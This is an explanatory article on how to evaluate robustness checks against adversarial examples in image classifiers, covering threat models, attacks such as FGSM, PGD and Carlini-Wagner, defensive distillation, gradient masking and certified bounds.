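# Criteria for evaluating robustness checks against adversarial examples in neural networks

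## What a robustness check measures and four requirements for it

A robustness check estimates how well a neural network withstands adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the network give a wrong output. The check may be an attack, in which a tester tries to make such inputs. It may also be a score computed from the network, or a proof that no such input exists within some distance of a given input. Researchers use these checks to decide whether a defence (a change to a network, its training or its inputs) has made the network harder to fool.

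Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes, and returns the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An adversarial version of a cat photograph can look unchanged to a person but be classified as "dog".

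Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. The two can differ widely. On the public *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the top CIFAR-10 network in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of at most 66.56%.

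### Threat models

Robust accuracy is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An attack is usually either untargeted, meaning the attacker succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, or targeted, meaning the network must output one particular wrong class.

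Most papers define the attacker's capabilities by a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses $\epsilon = 8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $0.5$ for $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ budget allows all 3,072 colour values to change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If every value changed by the full $8/255$, the change would have a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget, so robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in the other. An attack that exceeds the stated budget may reveal something about the network, but it does not refute the robustness claim.

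These budgets are a convenience, based on the idea that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows, so any change of label must be an error. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not limit themselves to small changes, but argue that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and its defence, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes black-box attacks as more practical, but explains that white-box testing shows how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

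### Two ways to put a number on robustness

Once the threat model is fixed, there are two standard quantities to estimate. One is the average worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its true label, $f$ the network and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula averages, over all inputs, the largest loss that an allowed change to each input can cause. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of inputs on which an ideal attacker could make the network answer wrongly, and robust accuracy is one minus that share.

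The other quantity is the mean smallest perturbation, the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the network gets wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')\neq y}\|x'-x\|_p\Big]$$

Two networks with the same average distance to the nearest adversarial example can differ in robust accuracy, and which one does better can depend on the budget. Suppose that every image in network A has its nearest adversarial example at a distance of 4/255, while in network B half the images have theirs at 1/255 and half at 7/255. At a budget of 3/255, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At 5/255, A has 0% and B still has 50%. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that the ranking of two defences can change with the budget, so they plot accuracy over a range of budgets.

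### What an attack can establish, and what a proof can

Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that for $\ell_p$ budgets the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers therefore bound the true value from above and below.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images, and a tester attacks those 90 and finds adversarial examples for 35. Those 35 are certain failures, because the tester has the altered images that fool the network. The other 55 survived this attack, but a better one might break some of them. The attack therefore gives an upper bound of 55% on robust accuracy.

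Now suppose a second tester computes certificates, which are proofs that no allowed perturbation changes the output for a given input. The tester obtains certificates with the correct label for 40 of the images, so robust accuracy is at least 40%. The remaining 15 images are undecided. Each either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is robust, but the proof method was too crude to show it. Better attacks can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, and better proofs can raise the lower bound. For the same network and budget, the lower bound cannot exceed the upper bound, a point that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes when it reports both figures side by side.

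The undecided part can be large. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) examined a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which adversarial examples are generated and trained on as training proceeds. The network looked robust under attack, but the certificate could confirm far less robustness than the attacks suggested. Only a network trained to improve the certificate was both robust and close to provably so. Such networks tend to be less accurate on clean inputs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* (2024) reports 49.82% clean and 34.89% certified accuracy for a training method called TAPS.

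How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack and its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close each came to the best combined result of all the attacks in the collection. The well-known attack APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A tester using the lower-scoring version would have overestimated the networks' robustness.

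Certificates also have limits. Each covers only the input for which it was computed, and some are statistical, with a small chance of error. In randomised smoothing, the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and $p$ is a lower confidence limit on the winning class's share of the vote. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 noisy copies, and sets the chance of error at one in a thousand. At that noise level, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires $p$ to be at least 0.84.

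Besides attacks and proofs, a third kind of check estimates robustness with a score. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected that measuring a network by one attack can confuse a weak attack with a robust network. Their score, CLEVER, uses the network's gradients (the rates at which its outputs change as each input number changes) to estimate a distance from an input within which no adversarial example exists. Because the score only estimates this lower bound, it can be too high.

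### When a check becomes a defence

A robustness check measures a network, whereas a defence changes it. In principle the two are separate, because a tester can attack a network without changing its answers to ordinary users. The distinction no longer holds once the outcome of the check affects what the system does with an input.

*Attack as Defense* (2021) measures how robust the network is at an input by the effort needed to attack it, and uses that measure to detect adversarial examples. Other systems alter the input. The anti-adversary layer, a component placed in front of a trained classifier, solves a small optimisation problem for each image and adds a perturbation meant to push the image away from the nearest error.

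In both cases, the evaluation must now cover the whole system. If a detector rejects 6 of the 90 clean images that the network used to classify correctly, the system gets only 84 right. The attacker's goal also changes, to finding an image that gets past the detector and fools the classifier. For a related reason, Croce and colleagues' leaderboard excludes systems that run an optimisation loop on each input. Standard attacks work poorly against these systems, so their robustness is easy to overstate.

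### The four requirements

The usefulness of a check's result depends on four requirements: the check uses no outside information, treats the input as the variable, does not reduce clean accuracy, and matches the threat model of untargeted attacks. These come from separate lines of work, and no standard reference appears to state them together. Carlini and colleagues come closest. In their formulas, the search is over inputs. They also ask evaluators to report clean accuracy, say whether an attack is targeted, and justify any secret, but these requests are scattered through a long checklist of evaluation errors.

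A check uses no outside information if its result depends only on the network, the input and the stated threat model. Otherwise, the effect of outside information can be mistaken for the network's robustness. In *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024) moved CIFAR-10 images step by step in the direction that lowers the loss on the true label, then fed them to an ordinary, undefended network. Robust accuracy rose from 0.18% with no steps to 83.64% after three and 99.86% after ten. The network hadn't changed, so the gain came from using the label. When they trained a separate model to shift the images without seeing the label, robust accuracy under a comparatively easy attack rose from 73.13% with no steps to 86.10% after one, but fell to 56.21% after seven. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the missing label explains the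 difference, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

"Outside information" has several senses, and they are not equally serious:

- True labels are legitimate when a tester scores a network on a test set, since otherwise nobody could say which answers are wrong. A check that runs on live inputs cannot have them.
- Auxiliary models are common. Of the nine defences examined in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), seven relied on a second network and one drew on a collection of additional images.
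- Attack samples, used to build or tune a check, tie its result to the attacks that produced them.
- Secrets are tolerable, in the view of Carlini and colleagues, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them through queries. Fresh random noise for each input can pass. A fixed random vector added to every output cannot, because an attacker recovers it by subtraction.
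- Extra training data changes the network and leaves the check alone. It matters for comparisons between networks, and RobustBench marks the entries that use it.

Treating the input as the parameter means that the search varies $x$ and holds the weights, written $\theta$, constant. Training does the reverse. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) sets the two operations next to each other, and in simplified form they are:

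$$x^{\dagger}=\arg\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta;x',y)\qquad\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\lambda\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t;x^{\dagger},y)$$

On the left is the attack, a search within the ball $B$ of allowed inputs. On the right is one step of adversarial training, with step size $\lambda$. A check that altered the weights would measure a different network from the one in use. For example, suppose a toy classifier answers "yes" when $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive. The input $(0.3, 0.5)$ gives 0.1, so the answer is yes. Moving each coordinate by 0.05 in the harmful direction gives the adversarial example $(0.25, 0.55)$, where the value is −0.05 and the answer is no. Changing the coefficient 2 to 1 also turns the answer for the original input to no, but it does not show how the original classifier handles nearby inputs.

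The requirement of no loss in clean accuracy matters most for checks that reject or alter inputs. It rules out robustness gained by classifying clean inputs badly. If a network labels every image "cat", no perturbation can change its output. Dong and colleagues count an attack as successful only on images that the network first classified correctly, so the success rate against this network is zero, but its clean accuracy on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 is 10%.

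The last requirement is that a check count every wrong class as a failure, as an untargeted attack does. If a photograph of a cat needs a change of 5/255 to be classified as a "dog" and 12/255 to be classified as a "truck", a tester with a budget of 8/255 who aims only at "truck" will fail and record the image as robust, even though the change to "dog" is within the budget. (In 2018, researchers openly disputed how far results from targeted attacks can stand in for untargeted ones.) For proofs, the same requirement applies to the margins, which are the differences between the true class's score and each of the others. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* certifies an image with bound-based proofs only if all of these margins, nine on CIFAR-10, are provably positive.

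### Why people evaluate robustness

How much each requirement matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues name three: to defend a system against someone who will attack it, to test the worst-case behaviour of a learning algorithm, and to measure progress towards human-level abilities.

Where the concern is a real attacker, the threat model should describe that attacker, and its assumptions about what the attacker doesn't know deserve the closest scrutiny. Requiring robustness to untargeted attacks may be stricter than necessary. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may care little about the opposite error. How much clean accuracy is worth giving up depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each error does. An undefended network might have 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and a defended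 one 87% and 50%. If all errors are equally harmful, the defended network does less harm only when more than about 14% of inputs are adversarial. If an error on an adversarial input is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to roughly one input in 600.

Worst-case testing is useful even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search can find it. When there is no attacker, nobody prefers a particular wrong answer, so any error counts and the check must use untargeted attacks. There is also no reason to keep details of the system secret.

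When a robustness check is used to compare a network with people, outside information and clean accuracy matter most. People recognise a slightly altered cat without being told the answer, and this ability doesn't make them worse at recognising ordinary cats. A network that needs the true label, or that loses much of its accuracy on unmodified images, has not matched human ability, however high its robust accuracy.

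## 2013 to 2017: searching over inputs while the weights stay fixed

Because a robustness check must treat the input as the variable, it is the reverse of training. The two optimisation problems can use the same loss:

$$\underbrace{\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta;x_i,y_i)}_{\text{training}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ L(\theta;x+\delta,y)}_{\text{robustness check}}$$

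Here $N$ is the number of training images and $\delta$ is the change to a single image. Training produces one network, but checking its robustness requires solving a new problem for every test image.

Backpropagation computes the gradients for both problems. It works backwards from the loss through the layers, calculating how fast the loss would change if each quantity in the network changed slightly. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$. Continuing the calculation back to the input layer gives $\nabla_x L$, which has one number for each pixel value. The number's sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how fast. This takes about as much computation as one training step on the same image. The main attacks of these years all use this gradient, and later checks compute scores from it, such as the Fisher information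 of the input.

The assumption that the weights are fixed is so basic to this work that *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits them from its formulas.

### The optimisation of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" and posed the search as a problem of smallest distance. Given an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, find the change $r$ that solves

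$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The condition $f(x+r)=l$ is hard to optimise directly because the label stays constant as the image changes and then jumps, so there is no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised $c\,|r| + L(x+r,l)$, where the loss $L$ is measured against the wrong label $l$ and falls as the network favours that label more. For each value of $c$ they ran L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients, and kept every pixel within its valid range. They then searched over $c$ for the smallest change that still produced the label $l$. Because a neural network's loss has many local minima, the distance they found is only an upper bound on the smallest distance.

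The method found adversarial examples for every image tested, on every network studied. In one demonstration, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, labelled various altered pictures "ostrich", although the changes were hard to see.

Szegedy and colleagues also compared the search with random noise, using MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made one small network with two hidden layers misclassify every image. On the same network, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. They described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit.

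### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search was slow, since it solved a long optimisation problem for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Near the original image, the loss is approximately linear in the change:

$$L(\theta;x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta;x,y)+\sum_i \delta_i g_i,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta;x,y).$$

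If each $\delta_i$ may be anything between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the sum is largest when every term is as large as possible. That happens when each input moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta;x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Under the approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The attack uses only the signs of those entries, so an input with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

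For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell threes from sevens on MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. For deeper networks the linear formula is only an approximation, but a maxout network, a type of multilayer network, still misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered with the same budget.

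### Why random sampling cannot replace search

A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, shows why search and noise have different effects. In this example, the score is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the answer is correct when the score is positive. Each input may change by up to 8/255, about 0.031.

The gradient of a linear score is simply the list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

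$$3072\times 0.01\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96 .$$

Now let a tester move each input up or down by the same 8/255 but decide the direction by a coin toss. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times \tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017 .$$

Both images change by the same amount in the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, but the effect on the score differs by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.

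If the original score is 0.5, the gradient-sign change lowers it to about −0.46, which makes the answer wrong. A random pattern of signs has a probability below $10^{-179}$ of doing the same. Even the best of a million random patterns would lower the score by only about 0.085, and the best of a billion by about 0.1. A tester who relied on sampling would record the image as robust, even though a change of about 4.2/255 per input, roughly half the budget, is enough to fool the classifier. Sampling fails because each draw ignores the results of earlier ones. Even without gradients, a tester could find the worst change in this example in about 3,072 trials by altering one input at a time and noting which direction lowers the score.

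*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for any linear classifier with $d$ inputs, random noise must with high probability be larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. For an attacker who searches within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the same theorem gives a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 3,072 inputs, searching a random subspace of only 100 dimensions would reduce the factor from about 55 to about 5.5, so even a restricted search is far better than noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a factor of at least 15 for uniform random noise on a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs.

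The example exaggerates how fast the damage from a gradient-sign change grows. Its weights stay at 0.01 however many inputs there are, so the damage is proportional to the number of inputs. In practice, developers start training with smaller weights when a layer has more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many common architectures the damage then grows as the square root of the input dimension, at least before training begins.

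Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that near-linear behaviour is the main reason adversarial examples exist. This explanation is disputed. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along straight lines leading away from an image. The FGSM direction crossed more of them than random directions did, whereas the linear explanation predicts that the image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. But a function with many pieces can still be nearly straight overall. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured the wrong class's score along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9.

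The idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets is also less accepted now. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that they form dense regions. Random sampling can miss even dense regions. In the linear example, the adversarial inputs fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, yet random noise within the budget almost never reaches them.

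### Defensive distillation and the Carlini and Wagner attack

A search over inputs can also fail, and the best-known early case is defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a way of making networks less sensitive to small changes. It alters the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which turns the class scores $z_i$ (called logits) into probabilities:

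$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets its temperature back to 1 when using it.

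Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes, altering at most 112 input values. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. They attributed the lower success rates to much smaller gradients. On CIFAR-10, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

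The small gradients came from the change of temperature. A network trained at $T=100$ learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to compensate for the division by $T$. When the defender sets $T$ back to 1, the large logits remain. Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 5 in the logits. The softmax then assigns that class a probability of 0.9933, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit has size 0.0067. If distillation raises the lead to 500, the gradient shrinks to about $10^{-217}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so an attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the input.

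*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) confirmed this on MNIST. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, dividing the logits by $T$ again and making two other small changes. The modified attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and altered about 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, though Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

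Dividing all the logits by the same positive number improves the search without changing which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays the same. An adversarial example found with the rescaled logits therefore also fools the original network.

Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed a stronger general attack. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$, but they replaced the loss with a function of the logits:

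$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

With $\kappa=0$, $g$ is positive as long as some other class has a higher score than $t$, and reaches zero once $t$ catches up. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the network favours $t$ by a clear margin. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Write each pixel as $x'_i=\tfrac12(\tanh w_i+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$. The optimiser can then vary $w$ freely and always produce a valid image.
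2. Take repeated gradient steps on $w$ for a fixed value of $c$. Carlini and Wagner used up to 10,000 when they compared versions of the attack.
3. Adjust $c$ by binary search to find the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly moves. If it is too large, the search rushes towards the wrong class and makes an unnecessarily large change.
4. Repeat from several random points near the image, since a single run can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

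When attacks on undefended networks targeted randomly chosen wrong classes, the function computed from logits succeeded every time, while the same formula computed from softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried, in each of three norms. Distillation somewhat increased the average distance to the adversarial examples. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance rose from 0.17 to 0.36, still below the budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The older attack's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, but the distance to the adversarial examples their own attack found had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

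Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, using a larger $\kappa$ to ensure that it misclassified them with high confidence. With $\kappa=40$, all of these examples also fooled the distilled network. FGSM still worked poorly after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) showed that attacks simpler and older than Carlini and Wagner's can also get past the defence.

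The original evaluation held the weights fixed and varied the input, as required, but its result was wrong because the search was too weak. Later work found the same problem in many other defences and called it gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner advise finding out why an attack failed before concluding that the network is robust.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole change. In a neural network the gradient can change as the image does, so a direction that raises the loss at first may later lower it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they moved every value by 1 per step, then clipped any that had moved further from its original value than the budget allowed. For a budget of 8, they used 10 steps.

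Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from a random point. Each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta;x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection treats each pixel value separately. Suppose that a value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the attack has already raised the value to 107, the next step would take it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can come down again.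 A value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, because the result must also be a valid image. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the projection shortens the whole change to length $\epsilon$ if it is too long.

The random start matters when the gradient at the original image points towards a poor solution. Suppose a classifier has a single input that may move by up to 8 units either way, and its answer becomes wrong if its score, initially 1, falls below zero. Raising the input reduces the score by 0.05 per unit. Lowering the input increases the score by 0.1 per unit for the first two units, then reduces it by 0.4 per unit. FGSM raises the input by 8, which leaves the score at 0.6 and the answer correct. Repeated gradient steps from the original input end at the same place. If the attack starts more than two units below the original input, gradient steps lower the input to the limit, where the score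 is −1.2 and the answer is wrong. A start chosen uniformly at random from the allowed range has a 37.5% chance of being in that region, and the chance that at least one of five independent starts is there is about 90%.

To test how much the starting point matters in real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the runs ended at many different inputs, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that such inputs could still exist at isolated points where gradient methods would not find them.

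The result of a PGD check depends on how hard the tester searches. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its robust MNIST network, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, had 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. The weights were the same in every test on each dataset, so the differences are due entirely to the search.

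PGD works within a fixed perturbation budget, while the Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Mądry and colleagues combined the two by using Carlini and Wagner's objective in PGD, and found 46.8% accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network, close to the 45.8% from ordinary PGD.

### Training against a search, and overfitting to it

Once a search is fast enough, developers can use it during training. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training set, but generating them with L-BFGS was slow. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples at every training step. They minimised the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained other networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. This gave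 little or no protection, as these networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the type of noise.

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem that contains both of the problems at the start of this section:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation. PGD attacks a batch of images, one gradient step updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and PGD attacks the next batch using the new weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure if the loss function is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. This method produced the CIFAR-10 network with 45.8% accuracy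 under PGD.

The danger is that the network learns to resist the particular search and remains vulnerable to others. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, tested for this with two search methods. One was the L-BFGS search of 2013. The other was their own, which identifies the region around an image where the network is exactly linear and uses linear programming to find the nearest adversarial example in that region. They fine-tuned an MNIST network with examples from one method, then measured it with both. The measure is the share of test images with an adversarial example within 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale:

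| Network | Clean accuracy | Found by L-BFGS | Found by linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-programming examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Fine-tuning on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the failures as measured by L-BFGS, but only about 3% as measured by linear programming. A developer who used L-BFGS for both training and testing would have greatly overestimated the improvement. The 5.03% figure could overstate the improvement for the same reason, since linear programming produced both the training examples and the measurement. However, L-BFGS also found fewer failures than before, which gives the figure some support. FGSM was the weakest search. On the original network, it found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images, while linear programming found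 several hundred.

Mądry and colleagues saw a more extreme form of this overfitting when they trained networks on FGSM examples with large budgets. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. They also criticised an earlier paper that had tested its networks only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that robust.

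Mądry and colleagues used PGD for both training and testing, so their results needed checking too. They added tests with more steps, a different objective and adversarial examples made for other networks. They also published their code and invited others to try to break the networks.

### What the requirement leaves out

The methods above assume that each input can change by any small amount, but stored images contain only whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can undo an attack. In the linear example, an image with a score of 0.5 needs a change of about 4.2 steps per input. Rounding down to 4 steps leaves a score of 0.02, so the answer stays correct, while a change of 5 steps still succeeds. Bastani and colleagues found that rounding caused errors in 8.3% of their adversarial examples from the MNIST training set. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before counting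 an attack as successful. When rounding undid an attack, they searched nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel value at a time, which always restored the attack.

Text is harder because there is no valid input halfway between two words. A gradient may suggest which word to replace, but the attacker still has to search among actual words, and the numerical distance between two words is a poor measure of whether replacing one with the other preserves the meaning.

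Even for images, a norm is a poor guide to what people notice. If a picture of fine black and white stripes shifts sideways by one stripe, every pixel changes by the maximum amount, yet the picture looks almost the same. This shift is far outside any usual budget, so a check limited to that budget would not test it. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perception, and Mądry and colleagues left broader measures of similarity to future work.

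An attacker who targets a camera cannot set the pixel values that reach the network. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. A large fraction still fooled the classifier, although the attack had made no allowance for the camera. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search for images and three-dimensional objects that remain adversarial across many transformations, such as rotation and zoom. The weights still stay fixed, but the attacker varies the printed image or the surface of the object, which determines the network's input together with the viewpoint. The requirement can cover such attacks if the threat model states what the attacker controls. It does not cover tampering with the training data or the weights, which calls for a different kind of test.

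## 2017 to 2019: checks that use only the network itself

In 2016 and 2017, several groups proposed ways to check each input to a network, so that the system can reject an adversarial example instead of misclassifying it. Because these checks run at test time, while the network is in use, they must be fast and work without true labels. Several relied on resources outside the original network, such as a second network or samples of known attacks.

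### Labels, detectors, attack samples and secrets

Many formulas, including the loss that FGSM increases, use the true label. This label is unknown at test time, so checks usually use the network's predicted class instead. A check can then measure how easily a small change would alter the output, but not whether the output was correct. If the input is already adversarial, the check measures how large a change is needed to move it out of the wrong class.

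An auxiliary detector is a second model that classifies inputs as clean or adversarial. Its output depends on its own weights, so two detectors attached to the same classifier can disagree about an image, even though the classifier's robustness at that image is fixed. A detector is also a classifier, so an attacker can look for inputs that fool it.

Most auxiliary detectors learn from samples of known attacks. They may learn to recognise traces that those attacks leave in an image, which may be unrelated to how close the image is to an error. A new attack may not leave the same traces.

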